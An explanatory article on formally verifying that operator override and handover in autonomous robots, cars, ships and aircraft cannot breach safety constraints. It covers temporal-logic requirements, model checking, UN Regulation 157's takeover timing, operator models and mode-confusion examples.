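# Human Override and Handover in Autonomous Systems: Verifying That Operator Commands Cannot Bypass Safety Constraints

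## What are override and handover, and what needs proving about them?

An override is a person's command that replaces what an automated machine is doing or is about to do. A handover is a transfer of control between the person and the automation, in either direction. Many autonomous robots, vehicles and aircraft allow both, because automation copes only with the situations its designers foresaw. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu's *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* lists this brittleness as one source of problems between people and automated systems. A person can step in when the automation meets a situation it wasn't designed for, but that person may be tired, or misinformed about what the machine is doing, and may give a command that causes an accident. So engineers want proof, or at least good evidence, that no command can push the machine into a condition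 it must never enter, and that the operator can still take control when it matters.

The vocabulary is not fully settled. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines an operator as the "person designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation". This definition is too narrow for override, where the person also steers and lifts, so here "operator" means anyone who supervises or commands the system, on board or remotely.

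For cars, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, defines "system override" as the driver's input to a control taking priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system is still active. A system that is still active may resume control when the driver lets go. In May 2026 the UK proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the regulation's introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). A deactivated system does not resume. The wording may change again, since a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported.

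A handover can also be gradual. In the ship trials in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a blending factor sets how much weight the joystick gets. At 0 the vessel steers itself, at 1 the operator has full manual override, and in between they share the steering. The blend guarantees the operator at least half the authority and ramps up to all of it. If the signal drops midway, the vessel goes back to steering itself.

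### An inspection robot in a radioactive store

The remaining definitions use an invented example, in which a wheeled robot with an arm inspects drums of waste in a radioactive store that people cannot enter. The operator watches through cameras from a control room. A shield door joins the store to a repair bay, which technicians enter through a gate. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) fitted a safety function to a similar real robot, a small four-wheeled commercial model meant for inspecting nuclear sites, and tested it in a simulated waste store and in a laboratory.

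The robot has four modes. A mode is a state of the system that fixes which commands the system accepts and what they do. (The OPC Foundation, an industrial standards body, has the shorter "state of the robot control system".)

| Mode | What moves the robot | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| AUTO | The automation, along a planned route | To MANUAL when the operator takes control; to SAFE STOP |
| MANUAL | The operator, by joystick, with the arm at up to full speed | To AUTO; to MAINTENANCE if the robot stands in the bay with its arm still; to SAFE STOP |
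| MAINTENANCE | The operator, with the arm at creep speed only; technicians may be beside it | To MANUAL if the gate is shut; to SAFE STOP |
| SAFE STOP | Nothing; brakes hold the wheels and the arm | To MANUAL, by a reset, if the gate is shut |

The "ifs" in the last column are guard conditions: tests that must be true before the robot changes mode or carries out a command.

MAINTENANCE is a hazardous mode, meaning one in which an ordinary command could cause harm. Swinging the arm at full speed is routine in the store but could kill a technician in the bay. The same joystick push therefore has to do different things in different modes, which can lead to mode confusion, where the operator is mistaken about which mode the robot is in.

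Override and handover overlap, but either can happen without the other. When the operator takes control of a robot in AUTO, the action is both an override and a handover. Pressing the stop button is an override but not a handover to the operator, because nobody is driving afterwards. If the robot meets a fallen drum, halts and signals the operator to take over, that is a handover without an override.

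A safety constraint is a condition on the system's state that must always hold. The robot starts with two. Its arm must never move faster than creep speed while the gate is open. The robot must also never be in SAFE STOP in the shield doorway, because its brakes would hold it there and the door could not close.

### Two requirements that can conflict

The first thing to prove is that no sequence of commands leads to a forbidden state. "No sequence" covers the operator, the technicians and the automation, acting in any order. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. For the arm and the gate the requirement is:

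G ¬(gate open ∧ arm fast)

G stands for "globally", or always, ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and". The formula means that in every possible run, the gate is never open while the arm is moving fast. A statement that is true in every state the system can reach is called an invariant, so a single reachable state where it is false shows that it is not one.

The second thing to prove is that the operator can get control, or a stop, within a stated time. Take two seconds as the limit:

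G (take control → F≤2 (MANUAL ∨ SAFE STOP))

G (stop → F≤2 SAFE STOP)

The arrow means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". F means "eventually", that is, now or at some later moment. The subscript adds a deadline, so F≤T p is true at time t if p is true at some moment between t and t + T. The second line is a bounded-response property. It requires that whenever the operator presses stop, the robot is in SAFE STOP at some moment in the following two seconds.

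The deadline is the most important part of the requirement, and it is easily lost. Benjumea and colleagues required their robot to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 cm. Their model checker, the program that searched for violations, could not express explicit times, so they verified the formula G (too close → F stopped), which requires only that the robot eventually stop after getting too close. A robot that hits the obstacle and stops an hour later satisfies this formula. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave real-time checking to future work.

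A still weaker property is reachability, which requires only that some route to a state exists. Bolton and colleagues describe an analysis of a medical syringe pump in which Campos and Harrison wrote properties to show how to get from each of the interface's 54 states to every other. Reachability is worth having in a robot, but a route to MANUAL through four menus is not much use to an operator who has only two seconds to act.

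Each requirement is easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying both is difficult and sometimes impossible. A robot with no power never breaches the gate constraint. A robot that gives anyone full manual control whenever they ask meets the first response property but leaves the technician unprotected.

Suppose the shielding wall is 1.2 m thick, and the robot is 0.6 m long and moves at 0.3 m/s. It travels 1.8 m from the moment its front enters the doorway until its back leaves, which takes six seconds. If the operator presses stop three seconds in, the robot needs another three seconds to clear the doorway in either direction, ignoring the time to brake and turn round. It must either stop in the doorway, which breaches the safety constraint, or keep moving beyond the two seconds promised to the operator, so no controller can satisfy both formulas. The designer has to allow three seconds instead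 of two, raise the crossing speed to 0.45 m/s (so that the crossing takes four seconds and the nearer exit is never more than two seconds away), or perhaps drop the constraint if a blocked door turns out to be tolerable.

Benjumea and colleagues report that their robot stopped when it should, but they caution that stopping does not guarantee a safe state, particularly if the robot comes to rest near something hazardous.

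### How engineers check a design

The table of modes provides most of a state machine, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state of the robot combines one of the four modes with a gate that is open or shut and an arm that is slow or fast, giving 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conceivable states. The four states with an open gate and a fast arm are forbidden. Verification must determine whether any sequence of permitted steps reaches one of them.

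Model checking answers this by automatic search. The program starts from the initial state, follows every permitted step, does the same from each new state, and carries on until it has tested the property against everything it can reach. If it finds a violation it prints a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led there. For the robot as the table describes it, one such sequence runs like this:

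1. The robot stands in the bay in MAINTENANCE, with the gate open.
2. The technician leaves and shuts the gate.
3. The operator selects MANUAL, and the guard condition is true.
4. The technician comes back for a forgotten torch and opens the gate.
5. The operator swings the arm at full speed.

Every step is legal, but the guard condition is faulty because it tests the gate only when the mode changes. A lock that releases the gate only in MAINTENANCE or SAFE STOP, and only once the arm has slowed, closes this route. With the lock added to the model, the search finds no other route. A reviewer might well have spotted this one by eye, but real designs have many more than sixteen states.

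A model can also have too many states for a computer to search. If each of an arm's six joints can take a hundred positions, the arm alone has 100⁶, or a million million, configurations. Each added element multiplies the number of states until the search runs out of memory or time, a problem called state explosion. Continuous quantities are harder still, and in 2013 Bolton and colleagues put the limit of the techniques for handling them at about half a dozen variables. They add that analysts can attach clocks to a model but can fully verify only the simpler models of that kind. Guarantees concerning the operator tend to be harder to prove than safety invariants because a two-second deadline requires a clock and an invariant does not. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, names UPPAAL as a model checker that accepts timed models.

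In theorem proving, the analyst states axioms about the system and deduces the property from them, while software checks the steps and fills in routine ones. This method can handle infinitely many states because it does not enumerate them. Luckcuck cites a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground rover keeps its distance from fixed and moving obstacles, in which software carried out 85% of the steps automatically. A smaller proof in *Safe-ROS* covers the component of an inspection robot that passes on speed commands. It shows that the component outputs zero speed whenever a stop request is active, whatever command it receives. The commands came from navigation software, but the same logic would apply to a joystick. Theorem proving takes skilled labour, and Bolton and colleagues think it is less likely than model checking to reveal unanticipated problems because the analyst guides the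 proof.

In run-time checking, a monitor compares events with a formal description of correct behaviour while the machine operates. When they differ, it records the fault, alerts somebody or acts. Monitoring that can prevent wrong behaviour is called enforcement, and a component that does this by checking and changing commands is called a safety filter. A monitor uses memory and processing time, though it is usually simpler than the system it monitors.

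Most research on formal methods for autonomous robots uses model checking. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues counted 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025). Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 used run-time verification and 18 used theorem proving, with some using more than one method. Theorem proving has become more common in recent years, and Azaiez and colleagues suggest that state explosion in model checking may be the reason.

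Every method that reasons from a model can prove things only about that model, which may be wrong. The robot's sixteen states, for example, don't include one in which the gate is open but its switch, which a technician has taped down, reports it shut. Luckcuck calls the difference between design-time models and the world the "reality gap" and regards run-time checks as one way to bridge it, but they work only to the extent that the sensors are right. In *Safe-ROS*, the model checker verified a property about beliefs: if the software believes the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. When Benjumea and colleagues moved obstacles into the robot's path in the laboratory, the robot stopped every time. These tests are reassuring about the sensor, but they are not part of the proof.

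### What can happen to a dangerous command

Suppose another safety constraint requires the robot to keep its arm at least 10 cm from every drum. The operator, trying to free a jammed lid, commands the arm to move to 4 cm from the drum.

The system can refuse the command, in which case the arm does not move. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) takes this approach with a drone, which treats the operator's signal as a request for a manoeuvre and tests it against constraints before carrying it out.

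It can alter the command so that the arm starts moving but stops at 10 cm. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests in which software on an F-16 fighter left the pilot in control when that was safe and otherwise changed the pilot's inputs as little as possible to keep the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and area. The operator gets most of what they asked for but has to notice that the command was changed.

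Or the system can obey, once the operator has extra authority. A supervisor turns a key and the arm goes to 4 cm. This differs from the other two in what there is left to prove. Refusal and alteration leave the invariant as it was, G ¬(arm within 10 cm). With the key, the most that anyone can prove is:

G (arm within 10 cm → authorised)

When a person can authorize an exception to a safety constraint, the system is only as safe as that person's decision. The closest experiment, in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), tested an approval gate on a robot's actions rather than on an operator's own commands. The system blocked every high-risk request that lacked human approval, but let all of them through when the gate was removed. This is good evidence that the gate works. However, the approvals were simulated and drawn at random, so the experiment does not show whether a real supervisor would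 grant them wisely.

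## How is a handover between person and machine modelled?

In the inspection robot's table of modes, the change from AUTO to MANUAL is a single step. In practice a handover takes seconds, because the operator has to notice the signal, work out what is happening and take the controls. Most handover failures happen in that interval. Engineers therefore model a handover as a timed state machine, which has states and guard conditions like the robot's, plus clocks, so that a deadline can force a change of state.

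### A handover protocol, step by step

A car is a better example here than the robot, because at motorway speed it cannot just halt and wait for instructions. Suppose its automation can drive on a motorway but not through roadworks. When roadworks come into view, the automation issues a takeover request, a signal that the operator (here, the driver) must take control. If the driver does not respond in time, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in this case braking to a standstill in its lane. A backup controller, simpler than the main automation and easier to trust, carries out the manoeuvre.

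| State | In control | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVING | Automation | The automation detects its limit ahead and issues a takeover request |
| REQUESTED | Automation | The operator acknowledges by taking the wheel, or the deadline passes |
| ACKNOWLEDGED | Automation | The car finds the operator ready and transfers control, or the deadline passes |
| CONFIRMING | Operator | The operator confirms by steering, braking or pressing a button, or a second goes by without any of these |
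| MANUAL | Operator | The operator hands control back |
| FALLBACK | Backup controller | The car comes to rest, or the operator completes a new takeover |

Whenever a deadline passes, the car goes to FALLBACK. The main clock starts with the request and must keep running after the acknowledgement. If it stopped when the operator touched the wheel, an operator who then turned away would leave the car in ACKNOWLEDGED indefinitely, and the automation would drive into the roadworks. The CONFIRMING state exists because the car's evidence about the operator may be wrong, for example when a bottle wedged in the steering wheel is detected as a hand.

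In the language of bounded response, the requirement on the request is:

G (request → F≤T (operator in control ∨ backup in control))

The protocol also needs exactly one controller at every instant. If there were two, the automation could steer left while the operator steered right. The need for at least one controller is easier to overlook. If the automation gave up control when the handover was requested, and the operator took three seconds to grasp the wheel, a car travelling at 25 m/s would cover 75 m with nobody driving. In the table, the automation keeps control until the transfer, so there is no such gap.

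This property is easy to guarantee inside a single computer, because one variable holds the name of the current controller and a variable has one value at a time. It is harder to guarantee for the inspection robot, because the operator sits in another room and the robot and the control room each keep a copy of that variable. No exchange of messages over an unreliable link can confirm to both sides that the copies agree, since the last message may have been lost. The usual solution is to treat the robot's copy as the correct one. The control-room screen may then be wrong for a moment, which is dangerous if the robot has transferred control and the operator doesn't know it. The confirmation step limits the damage, because the backup controller takes over a second later if there is no confirmation.

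No command from the previous controller should remain active after the handover either. Suppose the automation has queued an order to speed up, and the operator takes over and brakes. If the queue is not cleared, the car brakes and then accelerates. One remedy is to number the transfers, stamp every command with the current number and discard any command whose number is out of date. Numbering does not deal with physical inputs, such as a joystick left pushed forward, so the transfer also needs a guard condition that the stick is in neutral or matches what the machine is already doing.

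The last case is the loss of the link between the robot and the control room. Suppose the robot expects a message from the control room every tenth of a second. If none arrives for half a second in MANUAL, the backup controller takes over. If the robot is standing in the shield doorway, the backup controller has to move it clear before applying the brakes. If the messages stop while the automation is in control and a request is pending, the robot treats the request as unanswered and the clock keeps running.

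A timed model checker can search for violations of all of these properties, provided that the designer has put a number on T.

### Working out the time budget

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the last moment at which the operator, or a fallback, can still act safely. Say the car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h), detects the roadworks 400 m ahead and brakes at 4 m/s². Stopping from speed v at deceleration b takes a distance of v²/2b, here 625/8, or 78 m. The car can therefore travel another 322 m before it must start braking, which takes 12.9 s. If half a second passes between detecting the roadworks and showing the request, 12.4 s remain. For a distance d and a delay δ:

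time budget = (d − v²/2b)/v − δ

The operator has less time than this because CONFIRMING can last a second and the backup controller must still be able to stop the car afterwards. The transfer therefore has to happen within 11.4 s of the request.

The budget also leaves the operator no time to think once they have control. An operator who confirms at the last moment, with 78 m to go, and takes one more second to decide to brake has 53 m left and must brake at 5.9 m/s². This is possible on a dry road but may not be on a wet one. If the operator confirms and then never brakes, the car enters the roadworks even though every property of the protocol holds, because the protocol governs only who has control, not what the operator does with it.

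The result is sensitive to its inputs. If a bend hides the roadworks until the car is 200 m away, the budget falls from 12.4 s to 4.4 s. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 2 m/s², the stopping distance doubles and the budget is just over 9 s. A proof that the protocol is correct for a fixed T therefore covers only one combination of speed, sight distance and grip.

### UN Regulation 157

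The most developed legal version of this protocol is UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. It came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres.

The UN regulation calls the takeover request a "transition demand". After issuing it, the system keeps driving and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. The car must also suspend whatever the driver is watching on its built-in displays. If the driver does not take over, the system begins the minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request unless the car or the system has a severe fault. During the manoeuvre, the car should normally brake no harder than 4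 m/s², the figure in the example above.

For an event that the system can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. Together with the ten seconds, this fixes how far ahead the system has to know about its limit:

| Speed | Distance covered in 10 s | Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | Warning distance needed |
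|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 90 km/h | 250 m | 78 m | 328 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The car in the example has 400 m at 90 km/h and passes with more than two seconds to spare after its half-second delay. At 130 km/h, 400 m would not be enough, so a faster car needs a map or another source that reaches further than its sensors. On the slippery road, the car would need 406 m at 90 km/h and would narrowly fail.

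These warning distances apply only to events that the system can foresee. When something unexpected happens, the system issues the request when it detects the event. The same ten-second minimum applies, and the system has to handle the event by itself in the meantime.

The version of the regulation that the United Nations brought into force in January 2023 lets the driver override the system at any time, but not every touch counts as an override. Steering input counts only above a threshold of force and duration, which the manufacturer sets so that a knee against the wheel doesn't switch off the automation. Braking counts when the driver brakes harder than the system does. During a takeover request, holding the wheel ends automated driving if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance from the direction of their gaze. This corresponds to the check in the ACKNOWLEDGED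 state.

The driver's priority has one exception. If the system detects an imminent risk of collision caused by the driver's input, it may reduce or suppress that input. For example, the car may resist when a driver steers towards a lorry in the next lane. The clause permits this intervention but does not require it, so another approved car may let the same driver steer into the lorry.

Regulation 157 relies on very few assumptions about the person. Even if they are asleep, a car that meets the rules will stop before a foreseeable limit. Stopping in a motorway lane is safer than driving blind into roadworks, but the stationary car is still a hazard.

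GlobalAutoRegs lists a 2026 proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from UN Regulation 157 if they already have approval under the new, general UN regulation on automated driving systems. Regulation 157's ten-second minimum would then no longer apply to cars with those systems.

### Computing when to warn

Regulation 157 prescribes the warning time. Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, instead compute when to warn from a model of how the surroundings can behave. They use synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller that satisfies a specification written in temporal logic.

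The program treats the task as a game between the controller and its surroundings. If the controller can meet the specification whatever the surroundings do, it can run without a person. Otherwise the program finds a counterstrategy, a plan by which the surroundings, such as other traffic, could force a breach of the specification. Li and colleagues represent the counterstrategy as a graph and look for a set of moves whose removal cuts every route to a breach, choosing the set that requires the least human intervention. The automation then drives and warns the person when one of those moves may be about to happen, early enough to give them T steps to respond.

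Suppose a car has to change lanes before its own lane closes, and another car can block it in three steps, by approaching from behind, drawing level and then closing the gap. If the operator needs one step to respond, the warning can wait until the other car draws level. If they need two, it has to come as the other car approaches. If they need three, it has to come while the road is still clear, and then the operator might as well drive the whole way. A slower operator needs an earlier warning, and beyond some value of T the automation has nothing left to do.

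The model assumes that the person responds within T steps and then does the right thing. Under this assumption, the automation is guaranteed to keep to the specification while it is in charge and to warn the person in time. There is no guarantee if the person takes longer than T steps. A minimal-risk manoeuvre would cover that case, but only where stopping is safe.

### Switching by cost

An operator may also take control without any request, or fail to take it when they should. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) models this as a game in which the operator and the automation have the same goal. At each moment one of them has control, and each can either act, by asking for a switch or agreeing to one, or stay idle. Banik and Hovakimyan developed the model further in two 2026 papers.

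| In control now | Operator | Automation | In control next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Idle | Idle or acts | Operator |
| Operator | Acts | Idle | Operator |
| Operator | Acts | Acts | Automation |
| Automation | Idle | Idle or acts | Automation |
| Automation | Acts | Idle | Operator with probability p, otherwise automation |
| Automation | Acts | Acts | Operator |

The model gives control to either the operator or the automation, never both at once. The operator has the higher authority. The automation can never take control without the operator's agreement, but the operator can take control from the automation with probability p.

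The papers define p differently. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) calls it override propensity, the likelihood that the person uses their authority when the automation has not asked them to. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) defines it as the probability that an attempted override succeeds, given interface delays and the system's design. The mathematics is the same, but the remedy for a low p depends on its cause. If people are tired or too trusting, the designer can work on alerts and workload. Making people more alert won't compensate for a defective override, which is the problem if p is low because attempts often fail.

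The model then picks the cheapest course of action. Running the system costs something at each step, in tracking error or energy for example. Switching also has a cost, h for the operator's action (the mental effort of taking over, say) and a for the automation's. Let D be the extra future cost to be expected if the automation keeps control instead of the operator. When the automation is in control, the options cost, relative to having the operator in control for nothing:

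- both stay idle: D
- the operator overrides: h + (1 − p)D
- both act, so that control passes for certain: h + a

Overriding has a lower cost than staying idle once D exceeds h/p, and a joint handover has a lower cost than overriding once D exceeds a/(1 − p). With h = 2, a = 6 and p = 0.5, these thresholds are 4 and 12. If D is 3, both should stay idle. If D is 8, the operator should override, because the cost is 6 and either alternative has a cost of 8. If D is 15, a joint handover has the lowest cost, which is 8. A higher p lowers the first threshold, so an alert operator should override at a lower D.

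The published rule has a gap, however. Banik and Hovakimyan have the automation keep control whenever D is below h/p. If p falls to 0.1 while D stays at 15, the threshold h/p rises to 20, so the rule leaves the automation in control at a cost of 15, even though a joint handover still costs only 8. The proof in *Flip-Team* compares staying idle with overriding, and overriding with a joint handover, but never staying idle with a joint handover. This matters only when p is low, which is when the operator is inattentive and most needs a request from the automation. Calculating all three costs and choosing the option with the smallest would close the gap.

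For linear systems with quadratic costs, the thresholds can be computed in advance and do not depend on the state of the machine. This makes the method fast, and Banik and Hovakimyan report that it held a quadrotor's altitude at a lower cost than keeping either the person or the automation always in control. But the lack of dependence on state is odd from a safety engineer's point of view, because at a given moment the advice on who should have control is the same whether the quadrotor is a centimetre or ten metres from its intended height.

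The game also has no minimal-risk manoeuvre. If the automation asks for a handover and the operator stays idle, the automation keeps control. The versions with a common goal have no forbidden states either, only high-cost ones. The model can guarantee only the lowest expected cost, provided the costs and p are right. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p from observed interventions and leave calibration against real operators to future work. I would be wary of any p estimated from a quiet month of operation, since it may be a poor guide to the rare minute when the operator has to act.

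### Blending the two inputs

Every model so far gives control to one party at a time. The vessel in *Foundation models on the bridge*, a five-metre research ferry in a Norwegian harbour, instead adds the two inputs together while control passes to an operator on shore. The force on the vessel is:

τ_d = (1 − α)τ_m + (0.5 + 0.5α)τ_h

Here τ_m is the automation's command, τ_h is the operator's joystick command, and α is the blending factor. While the operator holds the stick past a small threshold, α rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time.

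The operator influences the vessel immediately but gains full control only gradually. At α = 0 the joystick has a weight of one half and the automation has a weight of one. If the automation commands full ahead and the operator commands full astern, the vessel is still pushed ahead at half force. The two commands cancel when α reaches one third, and after that the operator's command outweighs the automation's. Similarly, if the automation steers left round a buoy and the operator steers right, the vessel briefly steers neither way. The draft international code for autonomous ships, which the ferry's designers worked to, requires navigation automation to "allow for control to be taken immediately". Whether a blend meets that requirement depends on how short the transition time is.

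After the operator releases the stick, α stays at 1 for one transition time and then falls to 0 over another. An operator who lets go to read the screen therefore hands control of the vessel back to the machine without meaning to. The published rule for α also doesn't cover an operator who lets go while α is still rising, which is the kind of omission a model checker finds quickly.

Measured against the handover protocol, the blend never leaves the vessel without a controller, and it avoids a jolt at the transfer. However, it does not keep a single controller, because the automation's command still has some weight, which shrinks as the takeover proceeds. The blend relies on the operator to push the stick, and in the right direction. An operator who keeps pushing is guaranteed full control after the transition time. The formula does not keep the vessel away from the buoy, although other blends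 do enforce a safety limit.

The vessel must act on its own until the operator takes over. Stopping is not always safe at sea, for example beside a burning quay, so an AI model that interprets camera images chooses between holding position and up to 15 short paths. If the model times out or returns an invalid answer, the vessel holds position. In a test on 40 harbour scenes, the best model made a choice that at least 60% of human raters found acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position. The minimal-risk manoeuvre, which a handover protocol treats as the safe fallback, therefore missed that threshold in about a third of scenes even with the best model.

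The designers tried the whole sequence on the water with five people, all recruited internally. Three had never driven a boat, and none had driven one remotely. Each played a captain responsible for several ferries, one of which had encountered a diver's flag on a buoy that its automation did not recognise. Nobody told the participants what the object was. All five worked out the problem to some extent, took control and brought the ferry safely to the nearest dock.

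This result is encouraging about the controls but provides little evidence about the time budget. The experimenters triggered the alert by hand and brought each participant to the controls only after the ferry had begun its manoeuvre. The participants had already practised driving and knew that they would have to take over. The AI model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, and the paper cites takeover times of more than 20 seconds on inland vessels even in simplified conditions.

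The interviews afterwards showed that several participants had not understood whether the automation was steering or only making suggestions. Some missed the map markers that showed when the alert had begun and found the AI model's explanations too long to read while acting. The designers concluded that the screen should always show who has control, with an explicit notice at every change.

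## How is the operator modelled?

The search of the inspection robot's states assumed that the operator could press anything at any moment. Li and colleagues' method for timing warnings assumed that the operator always responds correctly and in time. Most operator models that engineers use fall between these two assumptions.

Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain that the person is the hardest part to model because human performance depends on factors such as workload, trust and boredom, which researchers struggle to define precisely or measure directly. Engineers can describe the machine because they design it, and domain experts can describe its surroundings.

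### Any command at any time

A model that assumes nothing about the operator lets them give any command in any state. A safety proof for this model covers experts, novices and saboteurs, because the search includes every command a real person could give. Rushby (2002) applies the same reasoning in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* when he leaves physical constraints out of a model. The looser model can do everything the real system can do and more, so if it never reaches a forbidden state, neither does the real system.

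This works for restrictions on commands but not for handovers. Take the claim that the operator will be in control within T of a takeover request:

G (request → F≤T operator in control)

An arbitrary operator may do nothing, so the model checker prints a counterexample in which the car issues the request and the operator stays asleep. The protocol in the previous section avoided this problem by letting the backup controller meet the requirement instead. To prove the claim as it stands, the designer has to add a premise about the person, with a reaction time R shorter than T:

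G (request → F≤R operator ready at the wheel) → G (request → F≤T operator in control)

A well-designed machine can guarantee that an operator who responds promptly gets control, but checking the machine can't establish whether an operator will respond promptly. A proof that a handover succeeds therefore holds only for operators who meet its assumptions, unlike a proof that the machine restricts commands, which holds for any operator.

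The arbitrary operator model is also unsuitable for some questions, because such an operator can press stop every time the robot sets off. No design that obeys the stop button can then guarantee that the robot will finish its inspection round.

### Following the procedure

A task model describes what the operator is supposed to do. Bolton and colleagues review several notations for writing task models, most of which break an activity into smaller activities and finally into single actions, such as pressing a button. Conditions determine when each activity may start, repeat or end. The model checker then explores only what a person following the procedure could do.

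Their example is a driver with a simple cruise control who has to pass merging traffic and then obey a traffic light. The model checker found a way to run the red light:

1. The driver reaches the desired speed and switches on the cruise control.
2. Another car merges, and the driver accelerates to get ahead of it and stays at the higher speed.
3. The light turns red, and the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator.
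4. The car slows to the cruise speed and holds it, all the way through the junction.

In the terms of the UN regulation on lane keeping, the driver overrode the cruise control without deactivating it. Every action the driver took is in the task model, so the fault lies in the interaction between the procedure and the machine. A search that allowed arbitrary driver actions would not have isolated this fault, because such a driver can run a red light simply by never braking.

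A proof against a task model covers only people who follow the procedure. If the procedure for the repair bay tells technicians to stay out until the operator has selected MAINTENANCE, the modelled technician never comes back for the forgotten torch. The robot's original design therefore passes the check despite its faulty guard condition.

### Adding mistakes

Analysts can put mistakes back into the procedure. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020) cites human reliability researcher Erik Hollnagel's list of eight basic forms of mistake. A person may repeat an action, omit it, do it too early or too late, reverse the order of two actions, replace one action with another, or insert an action from elsewhere in the task or one unrelated to it. The technician who returns repeats an earlier action by opening the gate again, so a search that allows one repetition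 finds the fault again.

Bolton and colleagues describe two ways to generate such mistakes automatically, so that the analyst doesn't have to guess which ones matter. One adds the possible errors to every action. The other alters the conditions for starting and ending activities, to imitate slips of attention. These methods revealed problems in a radiotherapy machine (the kind of device involved in the Therac-25 deaths) and in a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief.

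Both methods need a cap on the number of mistakes. If each step of a ten-step procedure can go wrong in eight ways, there is one way to carry it out without a mistake, 81 ways with at most one, 2,961 with at most two and 64,401 with at most three. The model checker has to combine each of these ways with everything the machine can do.

With a cap of two, a proof covers anyone who makes no more than two mistakes of the listed kinds. That is useful to know about a repair bay, but mistakes aren't independent, and an operator who has misread the situation may make five in a row.

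### Modelling how people think

A cognitive model represents a person's goals, their knowledge and the rules by which they choose the next action. It can therefore explain why someone would make a mistake, which generating mistakes alone does not. Bolton and colleagues describe a study in which Curzon and colleagues modelled a cash machine customer who wants cash above all and would also like the card back. Using a theorem prover, they showed that the customer could take the cash, consider the job done and leave the card behind. They then changed the machine to return the card first and proved that this particular mistake could no longer happen.

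A safety proof that models the operator with a psychological theory covers only the mistakes that the theory predicts. ACT-R and Soar, the best-known large simulations of human thought, lack the formal definition that a model checker needs. Askarpour finds that translating them into a formal model takes much work and training, and that existing translations are specific to their case studies. Soar also allows only one operation at a time, so it cannot represent a worker who signals to a robot while walking towards it.

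A probabilistic model assigns a likelihood to each thing the operator might do, and a proof then gives the probability of a breach instead of ruling one out. Askarpour suggests that if a dangerous act has a probability far below 0.001% and preventing it is very expensive, engineers might settle for a cheaper measure. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often operators have the chance to commit the act. If 1,000 robots each receive 300 commands a day, an act with a probability of 0.001% per command would happen about three times a day.

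Data for estimating the probabilities are also scarce. Askarpour points out that position data from phones and cameras can show a worker crossing a room but not handing a part to a robot's gripper.

### Mode confusion

An operator can follow the procedure correctly and still give a dangerous command if they are wrong about the machine's mode. In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) describe the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. The autopilot was in a different descent mode, in which the "3.3" on the display meant 3,300 feet per minute.

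Analysts look for such errors before they happen by modelling what the operator believes. In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) represent the operator's mental model, their idea of how the machine behaves, as a state machine. A program feeds the same events to this state machine and to the machine's real one, and searches for a state in which the two do not match.

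In the mode table of the inspection robot with the gate lock fitted, a reset always leads to MANUAL. The operator, however, has a simple and plausible mental model in which stop pauses the robot and reset resumes whatever it was doing.

| Event | Robot's mode | Mode the operator expects |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stands in the bay with the gate shut | MAINTENANCE | MAINTENANCE |
| The operator presses stop | SAFE STOP | SAFE STOP |
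| The operator presses reset | MANUAL | MAINTENANCE |

The operator expects the arm to creep, but the next push of the joystick swings it at full speed. The search for forbidden states could not have found this, because the gate stays shut and the safety constraint holds. The arm can still hit the wall of the bay, or a technician who went in and shut the gate behind them.

Suppose the designer makes a reset return the robot to MAINTENANCE if it stopped in that mode. Another search finds a different disagreement, in which the operator selects MAINTENANCE while the arm is still swinging and the guard condition blocks the change. An operator who doesn't know about the guard condition now expects creep speed from a robot that is still in MANUAL. Guard conditions protect the safety constraint, but each one can cause mode confusion if the operator doesn't notice that it blocked a change.

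#### The autopilot that forgot its altitude

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One captain, in an MD-88, had told the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and armed "altitude capture", the setting that makes the aircraft level off at the chosen height. As the aircraft neared that height, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the capture setting. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off. Because capture was no longer armed, the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500 only after the captain stepped in. The only warning that capture had been disarmed was a display window that went blank.

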